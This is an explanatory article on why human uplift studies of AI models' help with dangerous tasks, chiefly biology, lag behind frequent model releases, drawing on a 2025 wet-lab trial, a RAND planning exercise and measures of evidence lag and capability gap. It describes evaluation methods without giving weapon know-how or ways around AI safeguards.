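# How human uplift studies fall behind AI model releases, and how to close the gap

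## Uplift studies, capability thresholds and the pace of model releases

A human uplift study measures how much an AI model improves people's performance at a task. Researchers give some participants the model and others an ordinary alternative, such as internet search, then compare how the two groups do. Many studies concern useful work, such as programming, legal services or customer support. Others concern harm, such as whether a person without laboratory training could produce a dangerous virus with a chatbot's help. AI developers and governments use the results when deciding which models to release and what safeguards to apply.

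Uplift studies take months, and sometimes more than a year, while leading developers release a new flagship model about every two months. By the time a study appears, the model it tested has usually been superseded, meaning that its developer has released a successor, whether or not the old model is still available. People who must judge the dangers of the newest models therefore rely largely on evidence about older ones.

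### Uplift and the other ways to test a model

Uplift is how much a model improves people's performance compared with a stated alternative. If 30 of 100 people complete a task with the model and 20 of 100 complete it with internet search alone, the uplift is 10 percentage points. If the comparison group had worked with no tools, the uplift would probably have been larger, so an uplift figure means little unless the reader knows the alternative. Uplift can also be zero or negative, which is why *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls the term "human uplift study" a misnomer. It cites a study of software developers that did not find the expected gain.

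Most uplift studies are randomized controlled trials (RCTs), in which researchers randomly assign participants to groups called arms. For example, researchers might toss a coin to decide whether each of 60 biology students plans an experiment with a chatbot or with a search engine. The group without the model being tested is the control arm. Because assignment is random, the arms should be alike on average in skill, motivation and everything else, so a difference in results too large to be luck can be attributed to the model.

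Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run or were running human uplift studies and discussed 16 studies with them. All but one were RCTs with at least two arms. The smallest had fewer than 20 participants and the largest nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Six dealt with biology, and seven tried in some way to measure how much a model could help an attacker in the worst case. The interviewees did not expect to publish three of the studies, for proprietary or security reasons, so the public literature understates how much of this work is done.

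Red-team studies are often discussed alongside uplift studies. In a red-team study, people play attackers to find out what harm a model could help with. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, had experts probe Claude Opus 5.5 for help with inventing new chemical or biological weapons. The experts found that the model struggled to produce new ideas and made scientific errors that users without expertise in the area missed. Such findings are useful and fairly quick to obtain, but red-team studies often have no control arm, so they can't show how much better or worse the same people would have done without the model.

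A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that testers can rerun on any new model. On one of Anthropic's protein-design benchmarks, for example, Claude Mythos 5.1 ranked above Claude Opus 5, scoring 46.0% to 42.4%. Benchmarks are cheap to run because they don't involve human participants, but for the same reason they provide limited evidence of how much a model helps people.

### Thresholds, and forecasts of crossing them

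A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or government has said stronger safeguards are needed. A model reaches Anthropic's CB-1 threshold if it could give real help to a person with only basic technical training who wants to make a known kind of chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic treats its recent models as having reached CB-1 and releases them with automated filters that block requests for this kind of help. A higher threshold, CB-2, concerns new weapons, and Anthropic judged in September 2026 that Opus 5.5 had not reached it.

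OpenAI's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity applies to models that could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. According to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026), GPT-6 Astra was the first model the company placed at that level, and OpenAI slowed its release to add safety testing.

These two thresholds call for different evidence. CB-1 describes what a person can do with a model's help, so an uplift study tests it almost directly. OpenAI's cyber threshold describes what a model can do largely by itself, so a trial with human participants is at best supporting evidence. The delay in uplift studies therefore matters most when the feared harm involves a model helping an unskilled person, as in much of the concern about biology.

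A forecast of a threshold crossing gives a date or a probability for a stated ability. For example, it might give a 25% chance that, by the end of 2027, a novice using a frontier model (one of the most capable available at that date) can complete a named laboratory procedure without expert help. The wording has to be this specific so that people can check later whether the threshold was crossed.

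Such a forecast requires knowing how capable models are now and how fast they are improving. Benchmarks can measure both cheaply and often. The forecaster also needs some idea of how test scores translate into what a person can accomplish with a model, which is much harder to learn. Uplift studies provide the most direct evidence of this, and red-team reports and expert judgment provide some evidence between studies.

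Forecasts matter because safeguards take time to build; the filters that developers now use against biological misuse probably took teams of engineers months. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) make the same point about both safeguards and defensive technologies in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting safety tests. They ask developers to state which results, if any, would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, and to predict how models will perform in the near future. Paskov and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act already requires evaluations of frontier models and that laws in New York and California require developers to report safety evaluations publicly.

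### Why benchmarks stopped being enough

For several years, a benchmark could serve much of the purpose of an uplift study because models scored low. If a model answered biology questions much worse than experts did, a developer could argue that it couldn't help a novice as an expert could. This argument was never conclusive, since a novice knows far less than an expert and even a mediocre adviser may be some help. Still, a low score helped to rule out danger, and developers could get it within a release schedule.

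That ended in early 2025, when OpenAI's o3, a model that works through a problem step by step before it answers, outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. Troubleshooting means working out why an experiment has failed and what to change. People tend to learn this in the lab, and textbooks cover it poorly, so a model might reasonably have been expected to do badly on this test. Models have since overtaken experts on most of the biology benchmarks that developers had relied on.

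A high benchmark score is weaker evidence of danger than a low score is of safety. A benchmark question clearly describes a problem that its writer has already noticed. A novice in a laboratory has to notice and describe the problem alone, ask the model the right question, recognize bad answers, and carry out good ones by hand. The novice can fail at any of these steps even if the model's knowledge is flawless. Paskov and colleagues observe that multiple-choice benchmarks often leave out the user altogether, and by themselves these benchmarks predict real-world effects poorly.

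A trial in the summer of 2025 tested whether novices could use the ability that o3 had shown, which more benchmark questions could not settle. The trial put novices in a wet lab, a laboratory for handling liquids and biological material.

### Two clocks

Testers can rerun a benchmark on a new model in hours because the questions and scoring stay the same. An uplift study needs new participants each time, since people who have spent weeks on a set of tasks are no longer novices at them. If they repeated the tasks with a newer model, researchers would struggle to tell whether any improvement came from practice or from the model's better advice.

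Developers typically have days or a few weeks between the end of training and the planned release, so they limit human testing. Anthropic used only automated tests to assess the abilities in biology of Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from October 2026, explaining that the model was not at the frontier.

The table lists the main general-purpose models that OpenAI and Anthropic released from August 2025 to early December 2026. It leaves out cheaper variants, specialized coding and cybersecurity models, and models open only to approved organizations. It also omits Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, which Anthropic rated below Fable 5. The OpenAI dates come from *OpenAI API models* (2026) on endoflife.date, a public tracker of software lifecycles. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) for developers lists GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5 one day later. Most of the Anthropic dates come from Anthropic's *Release notes*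 (2026), but the first date is from its *System Card Addendum* (2025) and the last is from *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). For two models, Anthropic's documents give only the month.

| Release date | Developer | Model | Days since the developer's previous model here |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | – |
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5 | – |
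| 29 September 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 to 59 |
| 12 November 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | 97 |
| 24 November 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 56 |
| 11 December 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | 29 |
| 5 February 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 73 |
| 5 March 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 84 |
| 16 April 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 70 |
| 23 April 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 49 |
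| 28 May 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 42 |
| 9 June 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 12 |
| 9 July 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 77 |
| 1 September 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | 84 |
| 3 September 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 56 |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | under 30 |
| 9 November 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 40 to 69 |
| 17 November 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 75 |

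OpenAI released its eight models over 467 days, with seven intervals averaging 67 days. Anthropic's ten models have nine intervals averaging about 50 days. The missing release days hardly affect these averages, which depend only on the first date, the last date and the number of models. Moving Opus 4.1 from one end of August to the other changes Anthropic's average by about three days. Keeping up with both companies means studying 18 releases in the period, or roughly one every four weeks.

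The interval between releases depends on what counts as a new model. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI also released cheaper general-purpose models on three other dates, and including those makes the average gap that autumn 19 days. Counting only changes in the first digit of the version number gives almost 13 months between GPT-5 and GPT-6. Version numbers are a marketing choice, and judging how much each model improved on the last requires a measure of ability as well as release dates. For planning a study, the flagship interval of about two months is a sensible default.

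Models also change between releases. OpenAI offers software developers a model name, "chat-latest", that points to whatever model ChatGPT currently runs, and the company updated that model in June, August and October 2026. Researchers who relied on this name in a long study would have unintentionally tested several models. They can avoid this by using a snapshot, which is a fixed, dated version of a model. Even a model with a stable name can change. In September 2026 OpenAI fixed a bug that had weakened image understanding in two GPT-6 models, and advised customers who depended on images to rerun their evaluations. That advice is easy to follow for a benchmark, but nearly useless to researchers with 100 participants halfway through a trial.

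Developers also withdraw old models. OpenAI plans to remove o3 from its developer service on 11 December 2026, less than 20 months after its release. Outside researchers will then be unable to use that service to run a trial with o3, the model that made such trials seem urgent, or to repeat the virology test on it.

If a developer releases a new model every r months, about T/r newer models will have appeared by the time the results of a T-month study are published. At one release every 2.2 months, OpenAI's newest flagship at the start of a 12-month study will have five or six successors when the results are published.

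## Where the months go in an uplift study

The trial that put novices in a wet lab in the summer of 2025 is also the best-documented example of how long an uplift study takes. Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and watched them work for eight weeks. The project took a team of four more than a year, according to METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models and had a researcher on the trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the results on 18 February 2026.

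The laboratory sessions therefore took up less than a sixth of the time. The last one was on 22 August 2025, 180 days before the paper was published. If the "more than a year" ends at publication, the team spent at least four months on preparation, two months in the laboratory and six months on everything afterwards.

### Preparation

A study of misuse begins with a threat scenario, which describes the attacker, what they already know and where they might need help. Active Site chose a novice trying to learn laboratory skills with no human teacher. Researchers then turn the scenario into tasks that people can attempt safely and graders can score. Active Site's five tasks represented the skills needed to build a virus from a known genetic sequence: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. The virus was harmless, and the team kept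 the tasks biologically separate so nobody could combine the products into something dangerous.

These choices made the trial possible but limited what it could show. Participants did not have to obtain materials, equip a laboratory or join the steps into one project. Someone who passed every task would still have had to do all of this in a real attempt.

Many of the 16 practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed in July and August 2025 worried about task design. One, who was designing a cybersecurity study, said that if the tasks aren't realistic, "then who cares about the uplift that's given?" Another warned that finding no uplift on one route to harm does not rule it out on routes the study left out. The interviewers had contacted 53 experts, found through published uplift studies and referrals. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, so the interviews offer little information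 about developers' internal trials.

None of this work requires the newest model. A team can write and test its tasks before that model exists, then reuse them for the next one. Some interviewees wanted organizations to build shared libraries of tasks so that teams would not have to start from scratch.

Piloting comes next. In a pilot, a few people try the tasks so that researchers can fix confusing instructions and estimate how often each arm will succeed. These estimates determine how many participants the full study needs. For two equal arms with success rates p₁ and p₂, the approximate number per arm is

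n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here z_α depends on the risk of a false alarm the researchers accept, and z_β on how sure they want to be of detecting a real effect. Active Site accepted a 5% false-alarm risk and wanted a 90% chance of detecting the effect it expected, which makes the first factor about 8.6. Its pilots suggested that 18.8% of the control arm and 40.4% of the large language model (LLM) arm would complete the three central tasks. The formula then gives 72 people per arm, and the team settled on about 75.

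The pilots had badly overestimated how many people would succeed, and outside forecasters had been too optimistic as well. Only 6.6% of the control arm completed the three tasks, and at such low rates the sample was much too small. By the same formula, detecting a doubling from 6% to 12% would take about 385 people per arm. Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. They suggest larger pilots or longer studies, both of which would add to the delay.

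A team can pilot the control arm well in advance, since its participants use only the internet and don't need the new model. One practitioner proposed using AI agents as extra pilot participants. Agents could find broken instructions or unintended shortcuts quickly and cheaply, though they would probably be a poor guide to how often nervous beginners contaminate cell cultures.

Research on people also needs approval from an institutional review board, an independent ethics committee. The board approved Active Site's original protocol and every later amendment. A biosafety committee was also involved, and an advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security commented on the design. The team has not published how long each approval took, but METR lists ethics approval among the reasons the trial was slow to set up. Much of this review can happen early if the protocol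 does not depend on one named model. Active Site defined its treatment as the model families of three developers, which allowed for new releases.

Recruitment was the last large part of the preparation. Active Site advertised at universities, on social media and at community events around Boston. It sought 160 adults who had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques and could attend 39 four-hour weekday sessions. Most of the 153 who enrolled were undergraduates, so summer was probably a good time to run the trial, and a team that missed it might have had to wait.

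Experts are harder to recruit than novices, and nobody can recruit actual terrorists. One practitioner had studied law students because lawyers' time was too expensive. A team could keep a list of screened volunteers ready for the next trial, but the list would go out of date as people on it took biology courses or got better at using AI.

### A frozen model or a moving one

Researchers must also decide which model to test and whether to let it change during the study. Paskov and colleagues drew nine problems from their interviews and judged only this one to be new to research on LLMs. A drug's formula stays the same throughout a clinical trial, but a developer can change an AI product overnight without telling the researchers studying it.

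This happened to one of the practitioners. When the team started designing its experiment, the public models could run code and install software tools. Later, what was nominally the same model refused far more often, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. The practitioner pointed out that a three-month study could easily span a change like this without the researchers noticing. New safety filters, different hidden instructions or the loss of a tool can change the help that participants receive, even if the underlying model stays the same.

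The damage from a mid-trial model update depends on who receives it and when. If everyone in the LLM arm gets the new version on the same day, halfway through the trial, the comparison with the control arm is still fair because participants were randomly assigned. But the result is the uplift from several weeks of one version followed by several weeks of another, and it may not apply to either version alone. If the developer instead updates some accounts first, people in the same arm receive different treatments, and the researchers may not know who had which version.

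The obvious remedy is to use a fixed snapshot of the model. The practitioners wanted developers to guarantee access to one for the length of a study. They also wanted developers to label both the model and its surrounding settings, since the product can change even when the model doesn't.

Freezing a model has its own drawback, as *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (Nguyen, Babe and colleagues, 2024) shows. This study of 120 students had no control arm, so it did not measure uplift, but it faced the same timing problem. The researchers began piloting in November 2022 with OpenAI's Codex, then the most capable model for writing code, and kept the same version throughout. They recruited students between March and July 2023, planned a 75-minute session for each, and presented the paper in May 2024, 18 months after the pilot began.

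By then Codex was no longer the best model. It scored 46% on a standard programming benchmark, against 67% for GPT-4. Nguyen and colleagues reasonably pointed out that GPT-4 was slower, which would have frustrated the students, and that the model behind the free version of ChatGPT scored only 48%. Their results were therefore still relevant to tools that many people used, but less informative about frontier models. That would be a serious weakness in a study of dangerous capabilities.

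They also noted that models with openly available weights are better for reproducing a study. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can keep running the same version indefinitely. But the best open model they mentioned scored 48% on the same benchmark, so a team that chose it would have been studying a model well below the frontier.

Active Site changed which models its LLM arm could use during the trial and recorded the changes. On the first day, 26 June 2025, the arm could use Anthropic's Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 models, and several OpenAI models, including o3 and GPT-4.5. The team added GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August. METR counts four frontier model launches during the trial.

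These additions made the trial more current, but the newest models arrived late. GPT-5 was available for the last 12 of the 39 sessions and Opus 4.1 for the last five. Half of the LLM arm had passed the cell-growing task by day 31, and GPT-5 arrived 42 days after the start, so most of the help on that task must have come from older models. Participants could also switch freely between developers' models, so the trial measured the value of having the whole collection and can't show how much GPT-5 helped.

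A snapshot is better when a decision concerns one particular model, or when the sessions are short. A live product is more realistic for studying what people can do with whatever is on the market, provided the researchers log every version and change they can detect. Either way, it helps to choose the model just before the first session, so that it is new when the participants start. A model chosen before the tasks are written ages through the whole project. The drawback of choosing late is that the pilots will have used an older model, so their success rates may not hold for the new one.

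### Eight weeks in the laboratory

All 153 participants had four hours of training in using LLMs. The team then assigned 77 to the LLM arm and 76 to the control arm. Both arms could use search engines, online textbooks and YouTube. In the control arm, the team blocked AI tools on the laptops and on the network, including AI summaries in search results. In the LLM arm, the team provided models without the safety filters that normally stop dangerous requests.

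Participants received goals but no instructions. They had to work out what each task involved and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and they could try as often as they liked. This design is slow because cells take days to grow, some tasks required success at an earlier one, and participants needed time to learn from their mistakes.

The team can't do this part in advance, and eight weeks may even have been too short. A longer trial would give people more time to finish, but also more chances for the model to change, for participants to drop out and for the control arm to use AI secretly. In exit surveys, four people in the control arm admitted to occasionally using AI tools. Excluding them did not change any of the conclusions.

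Some problems appeared only after the work had started. On the second day, the team relaxed the standard for moving on from the first task because so few people were meeting it. After the sessions ended, but before anyone analyzing the data knew which participants had used AI, the team also lowered the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original figure. The original figure was unrealistic given the small quantities of material supplied. Changes like these are normal in a first attempt, and a second trial with the same tasks should need fewer.

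### Grading and analysis

Active Site had participants hand in samples under code names so that graders wouldn't know who had used an LLM. Two couriers who did no grading mixed the samples from both arms before passing them on. The team had also pre-registered the trial, publicly filing its main hypothesis and methods before the participants started. Later, while still blind to the arms, it filed a detailed analysis plan that replaced the original statistical test with one better suited to very small numbers of successes.

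Researchers can do nearly all of the work for these precautions before the data arrive. If they have already written the analysis code, the main comparison should take only hours once they learn which arm is which.

In the main comparison, four of the 77 people in the LLM arm (5.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 13%) and five of the 76 in the control arm (6.6%, about 3% to 14%) completed all three central tasks. The control arm's completion rate was 1.4 percentage points higher, with an interval from 9.9 points higher to 6.9 points lower.

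The table gives the results for each task. A ratio above 1 means more of the LLM arm succeeded. For the individual tasks other than growing cells, the success rates are calculated from the differences and ratios that Hong and colleagues report.

| Outcome | LLM arm | Control arm | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three central tasks | 5% | 7% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
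| Growing cells (central) | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA (central) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a virus (central) | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

The LLM arm did better on four of the five tasks, but every interval includes 1, so chance could explain any of these differences. The strongest sign of uplift was in growing cells, where the LLM arm succeeded in fewer attempts and about six days sooner on average. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of the LLM arm and 63% of the control arm passed this task, a statistically significant difference. However, the researchers made several comparisons and did not adjust for this.

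Because there were so few successes on the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues also fitted a Bayesian model, which updates broad starting assumptions with data, to all five tasks together. They assumed that uplift would be similar, though not identical, across tasks, so results from one task could inform the estimates for the others. They also accounted for differences in participants' skill. For a typical task of this kind, they estimated that the success rate with LLMs was 1.42 times the rate without them, with a 95% chance that the true ratio lay between 0.74 and 2.62. If 10 in 100 novices would succeed with the internet alone, about 14 would succeed with LLMs, but the number could plausibly be as low as 7 or as high as 26.

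The estimate deserves some caution because the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and its range includes a slight harm. It is more useful as an upper limit, since it makes a tripling of success unlikely for these models and users, but it doesn't show that the models gave no help.

The intermediate steps also suggest that LLMs helped somewhat. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps and recorded how far each person got. For 21 of the 22 steps, the share of people who got that far was larger in the LLM arm. A second Bayesian analysis put the probability that LLMs helped people get further at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. The models seem to have helped novices get started, but often didn't help them finish. In the DNA task, for example, the LLM arm submitted its first requests for materials sooner, but was no more likely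 to ask for the right ones, partly because the models often suggested incorrect sequences.

Analyzing how people used the models takes longer than counting successes. The LLM arm sent an average of 23 prompts per person per day, which leaves a lot of text to read. METR asks how researchers are supposed to search hundreds of pages for the places where a model gave bad advice. The analysis can still be worthwhile. About 40% of the LLM arm never uploaded an image, even though a photograph might have helped a model work out what had gone wrong. Participants in both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single LLM. A more practiced group might have gained more from the same models, which researchers could not have learned from the success rates alone.

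### Security review and publication

A study of biological misuse can contain information that would help an attacker, so someone has to decide what to publish. Active Site gave this job to its advisory board, which assessed the risks and authorized publication. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and one other funder of the trial each had a representative on the board. The funders could advise on the trial's design but had no authority over it.

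The team has not said how much of the six months after the last session went to analysis, writing and review. OpenAI and Anthropic released five more flagship models in that time, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6. If the main result had been ready within a month, the team could have briefed developers and governments privately before most of those releases.

One practitioner suggested that advisory boards handle such questions, and Paskov and colleagues discuss giving different readers different levels of detail. A review board could agree before the trial on what to release to whom, for instance success rates to everyone and transcripts to approved researchers. It would still have to check the final text for surprises, but it would already have settled the principles.

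### RAND's exercise of 2023

An earlier study suggests that leaving out laboratory work does not eliminate the delay. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), from the American policy institute RAND, examined whether LLMs could help people plan an attack. Fifteen teams of three played the attackers in four fictional scenarios and had to write a plan, but not carry out any biology. Each team had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on the task.

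This was a red-team study with a control arm. Four teams had only the internet, and the other 11 also had one of two LLMs. Twelve teams were meant to combine knowledge of strategy, biology and LLMs. The other three, which all had an LLM, lacked some of that expertise so that the researchers could explore how much prior knowledge mattered.

Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored every plan from 1 to 9 on whether the biology would work and whether the operation would succeed. The researchers combined the two scores with a geometric mean, the square root of their product. A plan that scored 9 for one and 1 for the other would get 3, instead of the 5 that an ordinary average would give. The lower score makes sense because an attack would fail if either half of the plan failed.

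The plans written with LLMs were not significantly more viable than those written without them. Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that differences between the teams probably mattered much more than access to an LLM. With only four control teams, one for each scenario, the exercise could have detected only a large effect. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Walsh (2024) argued that the limitations made the exercise more useful as a guide to future research than as a conclusive answer.

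RAND's *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024) found that two models from the summer of 2023 made no detectable difference. RAND announced the results on 25 January 2024, roughly half a year later, and in its summary limited the finding to the "existing generation" of models. The report calls the models only LLM A and LLM B, so readers cannot look up their benchmark scores and work out how far later models had moved beyond them. RAND also did not measure how close the models had come to being useful. As a result, readers in 2024 could not tell from the report whether the next model would make a difference.

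The exercise was far smaller than Active Site's wet-lab trial. Its 45 participants could spend at most 3,600 hours in total, compared with about 22,600 hours in the wet lab. Even so, it took about six months to get from model to publication, only modestly less than the almost eight months between the wet-lab trial's first session and its publication.

### Why a trial cannot simply be rerun

Repeating a finished trial with a new model requires fresh participants, so recruitment, the sessions and the grading all start again. One of the practitioners described reviewers asking for a repeat with each new model, as though the study were as easy to rerun as a benchmark.

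The comparison between the two trials would also be uncertain. Six months later, new participants will probably have more experience with AI, and those in the control arm may find better material online. If uplift rises from 5 to 15 percentage points, the increase may come from the new model or from its users' greater experience. Researchers can separate these explanations only by testing both models at the same time on similar people, which means keeping the old model available and recruiting an extra arm.

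A second trial should nevertheless be cheaper and faster than the first. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. This was not unusually expensive for the field, as METR estimates that two leading biology benchmarks cost about $0.4 million and $2.9 million. METR sees a shortage of capable staff, especially people who can run complicated operations, as a bigger obstacle than money.

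Most of the costs are fixed, and METR notes that letting participants use one more model is simple once they are there. That is true if the extra model joins the others in a single LLM arm, as GPT-5 did, but measuring how much it adds takes a separate arm, which is much more expensive. At Active Site's planned sample size, a separate arm would have meant another 75 novices, each needing laboratory space and eight weeks of pay.

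## Measuring how far behind the evidence is

When a study tested a superseded model, how much that matters depends partly on how far the model is behind current ones. A reader can work out the gap in a few minutes if the study gives the right dates.

### Dating a study

Working out how old a study's evidence is requires knowing the newest model it tested, when that model was released, when the data were collected, when the study was published, and when someone relies on the result. The last date is easy to forget, but if a study is published six months after its newest model was released, an official who cites it a year later is using evidence about an eighteen-month-old model.

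It can be hard to tell which model version a study tested, because researchers often name only the product. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) examined 40 studies and found only seven that identified a model precisely enough to determine the version. When a study says only "ChatGPT", readers have to date the model by the release of its family, although the participants may have used a much later version.

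Participants may also have made little use of the newest model in a study. In Active Site's wet-lab trial, that model was GPT-5, which became available late in the trial, so dating the trial by GPT-5 alone makes the evidence look more recent than it is. It is safer to add a second date for the best model available on the first day, OpenAI's o3.

Most papers leave out the dates of data collection. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) checked the full text of 4,757 papers that evaluated LLMs and found a test date in only 18.4% of them. When the date is missing, readers can still estimate a range, because the researchers must have tested the newest model in their study between its release and the paper's publication. For the publication date, Iacono uses the day an article first appeared online, because the date on a journal issue can be later.

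### Months, capability and generations

The simplest measure of distance is the evidence lag, the time between the release of the newest model a study tested and the moment someone relies on the study. It has three parts:

evidence lag = age of the model when testing ended + time from then to publication + time from publication to use

For someone reading the wet-lab trial on 5 December 2026, this is 15 + 180 + 290 = 485 days, or almost 16 months. About 60% of that lag has built up since publication. If Active Site had published the day after the last session, readers would have had the results six months sooner, but this would not have changed the lag in December 2026, which only a trial of newer models could reduce.

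Two models released a year apart may differ a little or a lot in ability, so it helps to compare abilities as well as release dates. The capability gap is the difference in measured ability between the model a study tested and the best model at a stated date. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, is a convenient scale for general ability. It estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only the differences between scores are meaningful.

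Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174, according to the 11 November 2026 issue of the group's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*. GPT-5 is 24 points behind. The table gives both measures for the wet-lab trial.

| Measure | Counting from GPT-5, the newest model tested | Counting from o3, the best model on the first day |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence lag at publication, 18 February 2026 | 6.4 months | 10.1 months |
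| Evidence lag on 5 December 2026 | 15.9 months | 19.6 months |
| Capability gap at publication | 6 points | 9 points |
| Capability gap on 5 December 2026 | 24 points | 27 points |

When the paper was published, the best public model was GPT-5.3 Codex, at 156, so about three quarters of the gap between GPT-5 and the frontier has opened since then. The original GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores 126, which means Fable 5.2 is about as far ahead of GPT-5 as GPT-5 was ahead of GPT-4. Using a trial of GPT-5 as evidence about Fable 5.2 therefore calls for about as much caution as using a trial of GPT-4 as evidence about GPT-5.

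The ECI measures general ability, so a model may be much better or worse at biology than its score suggests. If the old and new models both have scores on a relevant biology benchmark, the gap between those scores is worth reporting too.

Neither number includes changes in how people use a model. Iacono uses the term "system distance" for changes in the tools, search, memory and reasoning time around a model. The numbers also leave out speed. OpenAI estimated that GPT-6 Astra needs about 47% less time per computer task than GPT-5.6 Sol. This might matter to someone who is short of time, but a scale built from benchmark scores won't show it.

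People also describe old evidence as being some number of model generations behind. As with the intervals between releases, the number depends on what counts as a new model. OpenAI has released seven flagship successors to GPT-5, but has moved on by only one generation if we count by the first digit of the version number. At least nine models from various developers have set new ECI records since GPT-5.

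Gringras and Salahshoor define a generation by ability instead. They compared four pairs of models, with the models in each pair coming from the same family and one major generation apart, such as Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.6. The average gain was about 12 ECI points, and by that standard the wet-lab trial is two generations behind.

The count can range from one to nine depending on the rule, so it is useless unless the reader knows which rule was used. A count can still help when nobody has scored the tested model, or when a decision concerns a single developer's models. In those cases, the number of flagship successors is probably the clearest count.

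### Converting points into months

Many readers will find months easier to grasp than ECI points. The usual conversion divides the gap by the speed of the frontier:

months behind = 12 × capability gap ÷ points gained per year

The estimated lag in months depends on which rate of progress one uses. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work step by step as o3 does. The frontier for models without this ability had risen by only 6 points a year. A gap of 10 points would therefore equal 20 months at the slower rate and less than 9 at the faster one.

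Recent progress has been faster still. Fable 5.2 came out 15 months after GPT-5, so its 24-point lead corresponds to about 19 points a year. Epoch AI's trend, extended to Fable 5.2's release date, predicts a score of about 168, with a 90% prediction interval of roughly 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 scored at the very top of that range. GPT-6 Astra, the previous record holder, also beat the trend, scoring 169 in September against an expected 165, but was well within the prediction interval. Two results above the trend suggest that progress may have sped up, but they are not enough to establish a new trend.

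This affects the conversion from points to months. At 14 points a year, a 24-point gap equals almost 21 months, but the frontier took 15 months to cover it.

A better method, where the data allow it, is to look up when the frontier first reached the tested model's score. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, came out on 5 August 2025 and scores 140.7. OpenAI's o1 had already passed that score on 17 December 2024. A team that tested gpt-oss-120b on its release day would have been using a model nearly eight months behind the frontier in ability, even though measuring from the release date would have shown no lag.

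Small gaps deserve little weight with either method. Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. That uncertainty, about 3 points in each direction, equals two or three months of progress at the recent rate.

### How far behind published research is

When the wet-lab trial appeared, its newest model was 195 days old, which made it more current than the typical study. In Iacono's collection of 40 studies, which came out between July 2025 and July 2026, the median age of the newest model was 281 days, and the middle half ranged from 75 to 478 days. The median was 395 days for the 25 journal articles and 56 days for the 14 preprints, which researchers post without waiting for a journal.

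These figures describe the collection and can't be generalized to the whole field. Iacono chose the studies by hand to cover a wide range of subjects, found candidates with the help of an AI model, and had no second person check the coding. Individual cases still show that a recently posted study can contain old evidence. In three preprints posted on the same day in July 2026, the newest models were between 455 and 722 days old.

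*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) is a much larger audit, covering 11,628 records on LLMs from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. It measures the time from the release of the newest model family named in a paper's title or abstract to the paper's publication. The mean rose from about 4 months in early 2023 to about 18 months in the second quarter of 2026.

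Some of this increase was unavoidable, because ChatGPT was only a few months old in early 2023 and any model gets older as researchers keep using it. Bin Tareaf and colleagues calculated that the mean lag would have reached almost 33 months if researchers had kept to the 2023 mix of model families. Researchers did move to newer models, but this offset only 56% of the expected increase.

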